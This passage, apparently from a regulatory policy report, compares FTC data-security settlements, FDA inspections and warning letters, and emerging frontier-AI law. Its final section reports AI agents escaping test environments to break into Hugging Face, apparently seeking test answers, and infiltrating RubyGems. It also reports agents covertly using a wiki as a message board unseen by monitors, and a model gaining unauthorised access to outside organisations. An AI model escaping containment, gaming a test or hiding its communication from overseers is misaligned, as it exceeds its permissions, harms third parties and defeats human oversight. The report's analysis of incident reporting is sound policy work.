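The FTC's critics object that it has built a body of law out of cases that almost no court has tested. A company may settle because fighting would cost more, even if it did nothing wrong. Wyndham's lawyer was asked in court whether the FTC had ever declared poor cybersecurity unfair, and answered, "I don't think consent decrees count." The complaints also usually list several failures that were unreasonable "taken together", so a reader can't tell whether any one of them would have been enough.

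In their 2014 article *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog reply that the settlements work much like precedent in practice. The FTC publishes them and treats similar cases alike, and lawyers study them to advise clients. DFRLab's review supports the point about consistency, finding that the basic requirements barely changed over two decades and several changes of leadership. Law professor Justin Hurwitz answers that common law gets its authority from independent judges who hear both sides, while the FTC's settlements record only what the agency asked for and the company accepted.

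The *Wyndham* opinion falls between these positions. Ambro thought earlier complaints could help a company judge its risk, but agreed that the consent orders were little help in working out what the statute required. An order sets out what one company must do in future, which may be more than the law requires of everyone else. In 2007, for example, the FTC ordered Guidance Software to supervise its suppliers' security, although no supplier had caused its breach.

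Firms don't always learn from other firms' settlements. The FTC's 2018 complaint against Uber described the danger of leaving login keys on GitHub. Two years later, a hacker broke into Drizly with credentials from GitHub, and the FTC cited the Uber case as proof that Drizly should have known the risk.

The settlements also spread at least one bad security practice. In four complaints between 2008 and 2011, the FTC faulted companies for not requiring people to change their passwords regularly. By 2016, research suggested that forced changes did little for security, and the FTC's chief technologist publicly advised companies to reconsider them. The agency stopped including the charge, whereas it would have needed a formal amendment to remove the same requirement from a published rule. But a draft rule would also have given security experts a chance to object before any company had to comply.

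If the FTC wins a contested administrative case and issues a final order, it can seek penalties from any other company that knowingly engages in the same practice. The statute excludes consent orders from this power, so a settlement saves the FTC a trial but does not let it fine other companies for the same failure.

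## FDA warning letters and the rules behind them

While the FTC usually acts after a breach, the FDA inspects drug factories whether or not anyone has been hurt. Its record shows how well an ex ante rule works when the first penalty for breaking it is usually a public letter.

### From inspection to court

Drug manufacturers must follow rules called current good manufacturing practice, or CGMP. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson describe these as broad guidelines in ten areas, such as equipment and laboratory controls. A few are precise. For example, a manufacturer must run at least one test to confirm each ingredient's identity, because suppliers have sometimes sold toxic industrial solvents as cough syrup ingredients, and children abroad have died.

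Investigators who see possible violations list them on a Form 483 and give it to the plant's managers at the end of the visit. The FDA encourages firms to reply in writing within 15 days, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Form 483 and Warning Letter Statistics FY2016-FY2026* (2026). The FDA then classifies the inspection. Its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* covers 1,309 inspections in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). Investigators found nothing objectionable in 22 percent of them. In 60 percent they found problems that the FDA left the plant to correct, and in 18 percent the plant was in an unacceptable state.

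An unacceptable result often leads to a warning letter, which the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024) calls "informal and advisory". In the letter, the FDA asks for prompt voluntary correction. The letter also puts on record that the firm knew about the problem, which helps the FDA if it later goes to court. The agency can skip the letter and act at once, for instance if the violation is intentional or could injure someone.

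The FDA generally doesn't send a warning letter to a firm that has already fixed its violations, but a promise to fix them isn't enough. Firms have a good reason to finish the fixes early, because the FDA posts its warning letters online and doesn't post many of its Form 483s. The FDA's *kdc/one Chatsworth, Inc* (2026), a letter to a Californian manufacturer, is dated September 8 and went online two weeks later.

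Once the FDA has checked the corrections, it can send a close-out letter. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 3,678 warning letters issued since January 2020, which found that 431 of them (11.7 percent) had been closed out. Close-out took 486 days on average. Many of the other letters were too recent for a close-out, and some firms probably stopped selling the product, so the figure doesn't show that the other recipients ignored the FDA.

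If a firm doesn't correct its violations, the government can ask a court to seize its products or order it to stop making them. The FDA can't do this alone. *Litigating Authority for the FDA* (2022) calls the agency a "captive client" of the Justice Department, which decides whether and when to sue. But the FDA can stop foreign drugs at the border without going to court. In 2025 it added 76 firms to its import alerts over manufacturing problems, according to the FDA's *Office of Compliance Annual Report 2025* (2026).

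The FDA also can't order a recall of most drugs, so it has to persuade the manufacturer to do it. Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), in *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*, describe the case of the Indian company Kenil Healthcare. On March 26, 2025, the FDA recommended that Kenil recall every unexpired drug it had sold in the United States. Kenil agreed two weeks later and began the recall on April 24, after the FDA had tried several more times to reach it. In June the FDA published this history in a warning letter.

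A firm that disagrees with a warning letter can rarely challenge it in court. Federal courts generally review only final agency action, and the FDA says a letter isn't final because it doesn't commit the agency to doing anything. A federal appeals court agreed in 2012, in *Holistic Candlers and Consumers Association v. FDA*, a suit by makers and users of ear candles. The firm can argue its case to the FDA, or it can continue as before and see whether the government sues.

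### Why firms respond to an advisory letter

A bad inspection can prevent a plant from making new products, which gives firms a reason to comply beyond the threat of a lawsuit. The FDA analysed nearly 10,000 drug applications and supplements from fiscal 2024 and 2025 that required it to assess a factory. By May 2026 it had declined to approve 28 percent of them as submitted. The factory was a reason for that decision in 12 percent of all the submissions, and more than half of those named a plant that already had an unacceptable classification or was provisionally facing one.

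Suppose a plant needs $5 million of repairs and has a 5 percent chance of a court order that would cost it $20 million. The expected loss from ignoring the FDA is $1 million, so the plant doesn't make the repairs. Now suppose it is also waiting for approval of a drug that would earn $1 million a month, and the FDA will delay approval for a year unless the plant makes the repairs. The expected loss from ignoring the FDA is now $13 million, so the plant makes them.

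This pressure is weaker for manufacturers that don't need approval for each product. They can sell many over-the-counter drugs, such as sunscreens and hand sanitizers, without approval if the drugs meet a standard set of conditions. Over-the-counter products accounted for 61 of the 135 letters on drugs and biologics that followed inspections in fiscal 2025, more than any other category. That fits the example, although the FDA may also have chosen to inspect more of these manufacturers.

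Foreign firms can face a much quicker penalty. The FDA sometimes asks a plant for its records instead of visiting, and in fiscal 2025 it sent 22 warning letters after such requests. Twenty of them went to firms already on an import alert. A foreign plant can lose its American customers before it answers the letter, while an American plant can usually keep shipping while it disputes the letter.

### Inspection and letter counts

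| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug quality inspections by the FDA | 972 | 1,248 | +28% |
| Warning letters on drugs and biologics | 190 | 303 | +59% |
| Letters that followed an inspection | 111 | 135 | +22% |
| Letters that followed a review of websites, labels or records | 79 | 167 | +111% |

The 303 letters in fiscal 2025 include one about a medical device, which Hartmann and Oestreich leave out of the breakdown.

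Most of the increase had little to do with factories. The FDA sent 58 letters accusing telehealth companies of misleading advertising, and many of these companies sold weight-loss drugs that pharmacies had mixed themselves. Reviewing a website costs the agency much less than visiting a plant. In papers from 1996 and 1999, Mary Olson studied how the FDA's budget and political surroundings affect its choice of regulatory tools. The agency also cut its staff in 2025, and the pattern that year is consistent with a shift to cheaper tools, but the boom in weight-loss drugs is probably the larger cause.

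Inspections have recovered only partly from the pandemic. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 1,671 drug inspections in fiscal 2019, 365 in 2021 and 1,065 in 2023. Its count is broader than the FDA's in the table, so the two can't be compared directly. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* lists 3,732 inspections of drug and device makers in fiscal 2025, of which 355 followed a complaint or another sign of trouble. Nearly 43,000 such establishments were registered, so there was one inspection for every eleven or twelve. The FDA (2026) reports more than 17,000 inspections that year across all the products it regulates, including food.

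The FDA continued to send many letters in fiscal 2026. Reed Smith (2025), a law firm, counted 327 letters across all products between July 1 and December 3, 2025, 73 percent more than in the same period of 2024. Epstein Becker Green's *At the Half No Free Kicks in FDA’s 2026 Enforcement* (2026) reports 30 letters to telehealth sellers by early March and 25 in mid-June.

### How reliable the inspections are

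Macher and colleagues studied 14,162 inspections of 3,753 drug plants between 1990 and 2003. They found that some investigators were 30 percent more likely than the typical one to impose a sanction on a comparable plant, while others were 20 percent less likely. Training and recent experience explained part of the difference. The practical meaning of "adequate" therefore depends partly on which investigator visits, even though the rule is the same for everyone. But a plant usually learns the investigator's view while it can still fix the problem, unlike a company facing a jury after an accident.

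An inspection's result also depends on how much warning the plant gets. In fiscal 2025, 8 percent of inspections in China had the worst outcome, compared with 21.6 percent in the United States. The GAO told Congress in 2020 that the FDA announced foreign inspections up to 12 weeks ahead, which may have given firms time to fix problems, so the lower rate in China may not mean that its plants are better run. The FDA has since moved to expand surprise inspections abroad.

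Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, compared inspections of medical device plants with later recalls. Inspection results helped predict recalls, but were less informative when the same investigator returned to the same plant. They suspect that investigators grow complacent and suggest rotating them. Rotation would cost little, and it resembles the solution in the Gujarat experiment, which stopped plants from keeping the same friendly auditor.

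None of this shows that inspections make plants safer. The FDA targets riskier plants, so researchers can't simply compare inspected plants with uninspected ones, as they did with California's random inspections.

In fiscal 2019 the FDA finished inspecting a large backlog of plants it had never visited, and a quarter failed to meet manufacturing rules, according to Citeline's *First-Ever OTC Inspections Drove Surge Of FDA Warning Letters In FY 2019*. IntuitionLabs reports that 13 percent of drug inspections that year ended in the worst outcome. The two figures may define failure differently, and the backlog included many makers of over-the-counter products, which may have been worse run for other reasons. Still, the same published rules applied to all these plants, so the gap is indirect evidence that firms follow rules less closely when nobody inspects them.

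Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012) offer a related explanation in *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*. They found that drug plants' compliance tends to deteriorate with time since the last inspection. If so, the benefit of an inspection is temporary, and a long gap between inspections, like the one during the pandemic, could undo some of it.

### Correction by the recipient and deterrence of others

A warning letter could improve safety in two ways. The recipient might correct its violations, and other firms might read the letter and correct theirs before an inspector arrives. The evidence on both is mixed, and it is weaker for the effect on other firms.

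Recipients do respond when the correction is easy. In 2025 the FDA sent 44 notices to organisations that hadn't published required information about clinical trials. Nearly 90 percent have since published it. The FDA also told companies about errors in its register of drugs on sale, and they corrected more than 5,000 entries. It deactivated another 10,900 that companies hadn't fixed, though some were probably for products that nobody sold any more.

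Changing a product or a factory costs more, and firms do it less reliably. In *Recalls, Availability, and Content of Dietary Supplements Following FDA Warning Letters*, Pieter Cohen and colleagues (2022) followed up 31 supplements that the FDA had said contained prohibited ingredients. An average of six years later, only one had been recalled and nine were still on sale. The researchers tested those nine and found prohibited ingredients in five. The other 22 had left the market, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have left anyway.

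Empower Pharma, a large producer of custom-made drugs, received a warning letter in April 2025 that repeated several of the FDA's observations from 2022. The repeated observations included discoloured equipment in the area that should have been cleanest and weak procedures for preventing contamination of sterile drugs.

If published warning letters deterred other firms, common violations should become rarer over time. Hartmann and Oestreich found no significant change over about five years in the rules that inspection-based letters cite most often. In fiscal 2025, the most common citations were for weak quality control units, missing written procedures and untested ingredients. But the FDA selects plants for inspection where it expects trouble, so the letters don't show how common these violations are across the industry.

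The letters to telehealth companies are a somewhat better test, because any seller can read them and change its website within hours. The FDA sent dozens in September 2025 and still found more offenders in 2026. But new companies were entering a very profitable market, and there might have been many more violations without the letters. OSHA's press releases about dangerous workplaces influenced other employers, but each one announced a substantial fine, while a warning letter carries none.

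Share prices would not settle the question either, not least because many recipients are small private companies.

### The New England Compounding Center

Compounding pharmacies mix drugs for patients whose needs approved products don't meet, such as a child who can't swallow a tablet. The New England Compounding Center (NECC), near Boston, was officially a compounding pharmacy, but it also shipped drugs in bulk to clinics across the country. In 2002, state and federal inspectors visited NECC after patients who had received its steroid injections fell ill.

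The FDA inspected NECC again from September 2004 to January 2005 and sent a warning letter in December 2006, almost two years later. The agency mainly accused the company of copying commercial drugs and selling products without a prescription for a named patient. It also warned that an injectable cancer drug could become contaminated when NECC divided it into syringes. NECC disputed the letter in January 2007, and the FDA didn't answer until October 2008. The agency said it would inspect again but didn't return until people were dying.

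In 2012 NECC sold more than 17,000 vials of a steroid from three lots contaminated with fungus. Doctors injected nearly 14,000 people, mostly for back pain. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 753 infections and 64 deaths. When FDA investigators arrived that October, they found vials with dark matter floating in them. The agency tested 50 vials from one lot and found live microbes in all of them.

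The FDA's 2006 warning letter to NECC did not change how the company operated, partly because the law was unclear. States regulated pharmacies and the FDA regulated manufacturers, and Congress had tried to define the boundary between them in a 1997 statute. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down part of that statute, a limit on advertising, and appeals courts then disagreed about whether the rest was still valid. The FDA was reluctant to test its authority in court, and NECC made drugs on a manufacturer's scale while claiming that the less demanding rules for pharmacies applied to it.

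Liability didn't make NECC careful either. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2012, and victims had to share a fund of roughly $200 million that came largely from its owners, its insurers and other companies. Its president, Barry Cadden, went to prison for racketeering and fraud. These penalties may influence other pharmacists, but they didn't deter NECC's managers, who presumably didn't expect to face them.

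Congress responded in November 2013 with the Drug Quality and Security Act. The Act removed the advertising limit from the older statute and created a new category, the outsourcing facility, which may sell compounded drugs in bulk without individual prescriptions. In return, a facility must register, follow CGMP and report serious side effects. It also pays fees that help fund its inspections, according to the FDA's *FY 2025 CQA Annual Report*. Registration is voluntary, so a pharmacy can still avoid these duties by selling only to patients with prescriptions, or by breaking the law undetected.

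Under the new rules, 96 percent of the registered facilities that the FDA had inspected by mid-2025 had received at least one Form 483, which lists problems found during an inspection. This high rate is partly to be expected, because these businesses used to work under looser standards. There are also signs that facilities are correcting problems earlier. Of the ten outsourcing facilities that received warning letters in fiscal 2025, six had already recalled products.

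People often cite NECC to argue for ex ante rules, and the new duties probably would have caught its worst practices. But the FDA could have inspected NECC again at any time after 2006 and didn't. A clearer statute makes it easier for the agency to act, but regular inspections matter at least as much, because a rule on sterile manufacturing doesn't prevent fungal contamination if nobody checks that firms follow it.

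### Approval before sale and policing afterwards

A company must persuade the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but supplements need no such approval. Under a 1994 statute, the FDA must show that a supplement is unsafe before removing it from the market, although makers must notify the agency before using certain new ingredients.

This difference determines whether consumers bear the risk or sellers bear the expense when a product's safety is uncertain. In the 1990s, millions of Americans took ephedra, a stimulant herb, to lose weight. The FDA proposed limits on it in 1997 after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths, but withdrew much of the proposal when critics attacked the evidence. It did not ban ephedra supplements until 2004. If ephedra had needed approval as a drug, its sellers could not have sold it for weight loss until they had paid for trials.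 That requirement would have protected the people ephedra harmed, but sellers of a harmless herb would have had to pay for trials too.

Firms clearly spend more on testing when they need approval to sell a product. It is harder to say whether the testing is worth its cost. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) examines this question for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. The United States required longer and larger trials than the European Union, so new stents generally reached European patients first. European doctors had less evidence about them and learned more from using them.

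Grennan and Town built a model of how doctors choose stents and how manufacturers decide whether to test and launch them. More testing helps doctors avoid bad stents, but it delays good ones and keeps some manufacturers out of the market. Grennan and Town estimated that American testing requirements were close to the best overall level and that Europe would have gained from more testing. They also saw a possible benefit in collecting better evidence after launch. Their estimate applies to a device that doctors use often and whose failures show up fairly soon. Trials before sale would reveal less about a product with rarer or slower harms.

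The FDA can also miss serious dangers when it approves a drug. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits. A firm that expects such lawsuits has a reason to keep studying its drug after approval, but like the battery maker, it also has a reason not to look too closely. The incentive to keep studying is one theoretical argument for combining approval with liability.

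### Delay, closures and shortages

Strict manufacturing rules can reduce the drug supply. In late 2022, FDA investigators found torn and shredded quality records at a plant in India owned by Intas, which made about half of the American supply of cisplatin, a cheap and essential cancer drug. Intas stopped production. The FDA announced a shortage in February 2023, and by April a substitute, carboplatin, was scarce too because other manufacturers couldn't meet the extra demand. According to the FDA (2023), up to 500,000 Americans a year may have a cancer for which doctors prescribe this type of drug.

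In *The Much-Feared FDA Form 483, Part 3*, former FDA head Robert Califf explains that the price of an older generic drug often falls below the full cost of making it properly, which tempts manufacturers to skimp on quality or abandon the drug. Suppose a plant earns $1 million a year from such a drug and needs $15 million of repairs. The owner would sensibly close the production line, even if patients would lose far more than $15 million. The suppliers who stopped selling plastics to implant makers faced a similar choice.

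Managing shortages can also cost hospitals over $600 million a year, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Recommendation 3 Enhance Supply Chain Oversight* (2025). But a plant that keeps running with poor quality can cause shortages too if contamination eventually forces it to close or recall its products.

Researchers disagree about how often enforcement causes drug shortages. A 2016 GAO report found that plants tended to develop shortages soon after the FDA gave them its worst inspection result. But a badly run plant is more likely both to fail an inspection and to break down, so the shortages might have happened without FDA enforcement.

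Wang, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*, tried to separate the two explanations with instrumental variables. This method relies on something that changes a plant's inspection result without otherwise affecting its supply. In principle, an investigator's strictness might be an example, since two equally good plants could get different results from different investigators. Wang and colleagues found that the worst inspection result reduced the later risk of a shortage more than milder criticism did.

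This is the best available evidence that cited plants improve, because a plant that had only tidied its paperwork would presumably be just as likely to break down. However, the study measures supply and doesn't show what the plants spent. The cisplatin shortage doesn't contradict its average result. Most plants that fail inspection may repair their equipment and become more reliable, while an occasional closure causes a serious shortage because few other plants make the same drug.

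The FDA tries to limit that damage by treating scarce drugs differently. In 2023 it temporarily allowed imports of cisplatin from a Chinese manufacturer without American approval. Pink Sheet's *Don’t Stop Manufacturing Because Of An Inspection, FDA’s Cavazzoni Says* reports that Patrizia Cavazzoni, then head of the FDA's drug centre, urged manufacturers to contact the agency's shortage staff before stopping production over an inspection. This flexibility protects patients in the short run, but a manufacturer that knows the FDA won't risk closing its plant has less reason to pay for repairs.

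## How frontier AI developers have behaved under rules and lawsuits

The first American statute aimed at frontier AI developers took effect only in January 2026, a few months after lawsuits over chatbots began to multiply. Drug makers, by contrast, have worked under published manufacturing rules for decades. Most of the public evidence on how AI developers respond to rules and lawsuits concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI has had the best-documented accidents, but it is not necessarily the least careful developer.

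### Duties in late 2026

California became the first state with a statute specifically about frontier AI safety when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. He had vetoed a broader bill the year before. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

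Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which is its own plan for preventing catastrophes. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about certain incidents, and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The developer chooses its own precautions, much as companies did under the FTC's older data-security orders.

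New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 define a reportable incident in the same words as SB 53, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report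 on the hijacked German wiki*.

SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in every 13 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.2 billion, or eleven days' revenue.

The US federal government has no comparable statute. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced Claude models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Developers have a complaint similar to Coinbase's because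 they can't look up what would satisfy the government, but they learn the answer before release rather than in a lawsuit afterwards.

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The companies will hire the auditors themselves, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there.

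| Measure | Binding? | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report certain incidents | $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Similar, with the same definition of an incident | $1m, or $3m for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines available since August 2026 | Report serious incidents without undue delay | 3% of turnover or €15m |
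| EU code of practice | No, but signing it helps a developer show compliance with the Act | Report within 5 or 15 days | None of its own |
| US pre-release access | Voluntary on paper, but export controls are binding | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | Withdrawal of a model, in Anthropic's case |
| White House accord | No | Safety teams and auditors by December 31; standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027 | None |

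Developers disagree about how these laws should spread. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and has since backed stronger bills in other states, including one in Massachusetts that would make leading developers hire independent evaluators, according to Terms.Law (2026). OpenAI wants the states to converge on a single standard, which would give it the clarity large companies often want and stop each state from demanding more than the last.

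### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which chief executive Sam Altman described as the company's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without them (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026).

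OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it published with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified an ambiguous promise before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

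Here the firm wrote the standard and then interpreted it itself, whereas in the models of uncertain standards a firm has to guess what a court will demand. A precise promise about safeguards is easier to break than a vague one, so SB 53 gives developers a reason to make vague promises. But SB 53 does at least require developers to promise something, unlike the FTC's ban on deception.

SB 53 gave OpenAI a legal reason to explain in public why it thought the disputed safeguards were unnecessary, and outsiders could then challenge the explanation. But the dispute doesn't show that the law made OpenAI spend more on safety, since OpenAI released the model without those safeguards.

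### What OpenAI reported

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models working as agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find answers to the test. Hugging Face found that they had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

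Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later and also reported the incident to the EU.

OpenAI handled an earlier incident differently. In May, its agents infiltrated RubyGems, where programmers share software. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). The public learned of OpenAI's involvement in September from independent researchers. OpenAI said its agents had used the site only for harmless tasks and to gather public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI hadn't filed a formal report on RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson said in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident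 de sécurité*.

In a third case, agents used a dormant German wiki for software developers as a message board. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the researchers published their report (cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

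| Incident | Who made it public | Formal report to the EU |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May 2026 | Independent researchers, in September | None as of September 18 |
| German wiki, spring 2026 | Independent researchers, in September | Yes according to The Next Web, no according to Euractiv |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, followed by OpenAI | Yes |

The Next Web cites a named Commission spokesperson who confirmed that a report on the wiki had arrived but wouldn't say when, so it is unclear whether OpenAI filed it before or after the researchers went public.

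The pattern fits Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting, in which a firm confesses if it would probably be caught anyway. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI had little to gain by staying silent. Nobody outside OpenAI had publicly connected the company to the other two incidents. But the Hugging Face break-in was also the most serious of the three, and OpenAI may have thought that the others didn't have to be reported. Euractiv suggests that the company interprets the EU's reporting duty narrowly.

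In October 2026, the EU's AI Office sent its first known requests for information under its new powers, to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. Supplying incomplete information can lead to a fine, so these requests put more pressure on the companies than the original reporting duty did.

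### How narrow definitions leave incidents out

The states' shared definition of a "critical safety incident" has four categories. Three require actual harm: an injury or death after someone tampers with or steals a model, an injury or death after a developer loses control of one, or a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage.

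The fourth category covers an incident only if it meets three conditions: the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, it did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and it did so in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face incident arguably met the first two conditions, but they doubt that it met the third. If a company's lawyer gave each condition an even and independent chance of being met, the incident would have a one in eight chance of qualifying.

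Even a developer that has to report an incident needs to provide little more than the date and a short summary. Regulators would not know how hard the test environment was to escape, or whether the developer had seen earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report any event that reveals an unexpected dangerous ability or a security failure, even if it hurts no one.

European law leaves different gaps. It doesn't clearly say how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. It also exempts research and testing on models that aren't on the market. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how the law applies when such a model escapes a test and affects real systems. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the attack was reportable anyway,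 but that future incidents may not be.

The exemption matters because developers often use their most capable models internally for months before anyone else can. A law that applies only once a product is sold suits products like table saws, which rarely injure people outside the company before then.

A developer also can't report what it hasn't noticed. According to The Next Web, none of the monitoring caught the agents' takeover of the wiki. If reports lead to penalties and lawsuits, a developer could reduce both by monitoring less, like the battery company that preferred not to test. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that a developer has a reason to make its risk assessments superficial if it has to report only what they find and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

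### Chatbot injury suits

Families began suing OpenAI before the American reporting duties took effect. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. Seven more suits followed in California that November on behalf of teenagers and adults. They allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits.

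In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's risks to public safety. Its claims include negligence, strict liability, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The FTC's order against Drizly's chief executive created similar personal pressure.

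Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

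The eight states suing OpenAI rely on general consumer protection laws, but some of the remedies they seek resemble ex ante rules. They ask judges to order changes to ChatGPT. Some also ask for limits on developing self-improving models unless the developer can show that the models share human values, as Xinhua reported in *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If a court agreed, OpenAI would have to follow a rule that no legislature had passed and that didn't apply to its competitors.

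OpenAI has added several safeguards over this period, and the order of events helps to show why.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 4, 2025 | OpenAI announces reminders to take breaks |
| August 26, 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue |
| September 2, 2025 | OpenAI announces parental controls |
| September 11, 2025 | The FTC opens an inquiry into AI companions |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI releases the parental controls |
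| June 2026 | Florida sues |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter safeguards |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue |

The parental controls are the change that liability most plausibly caused. OpenAI announced them a week after the Raine suit and released them within five weeks of it, long before a court could rule. But the suit also brought enormous publicity, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Engineers may also have started work on the controls before the suit. OpenAI announced the break reminders before the suit, so they can't be a response to it.

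ChatGPT for Teens is harder to attribute to a single cause. When it appeared, OpenAI already faced suits from families and Florida, and it also had a commercial reason to reassure parents. The size of potential payments was also becoming clearer. Levy noted in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) that the states sued after Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

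These safeguards show that OpenAI changed its product, but there is no good public measure of how much they cost or how many people they protected. The states that sued in October evidently thought the safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI replied that its age-specific protections were "industry-leading" and that many other AI products lacked them.

### California's suit over the escaped agents

A month after the Hugging Face incident, 15 states were demanding information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. He sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026.

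The suit rests on two old, general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, much like the statute behind the FTC's data-security cases. The public-nuisance law lets the state stop conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. The cover page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites these two laws but not SB 53. Bonta could still use a breach of SB 53 as an example of an unlawful practice, but his choice suggests that the new statute alone didn't give him what he wanted.

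California makes several allegations, none of which a court has yet decided:

- OpenAI knew that its experimental models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, so the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable.
- It ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.
- It misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring.
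- It admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By then it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.
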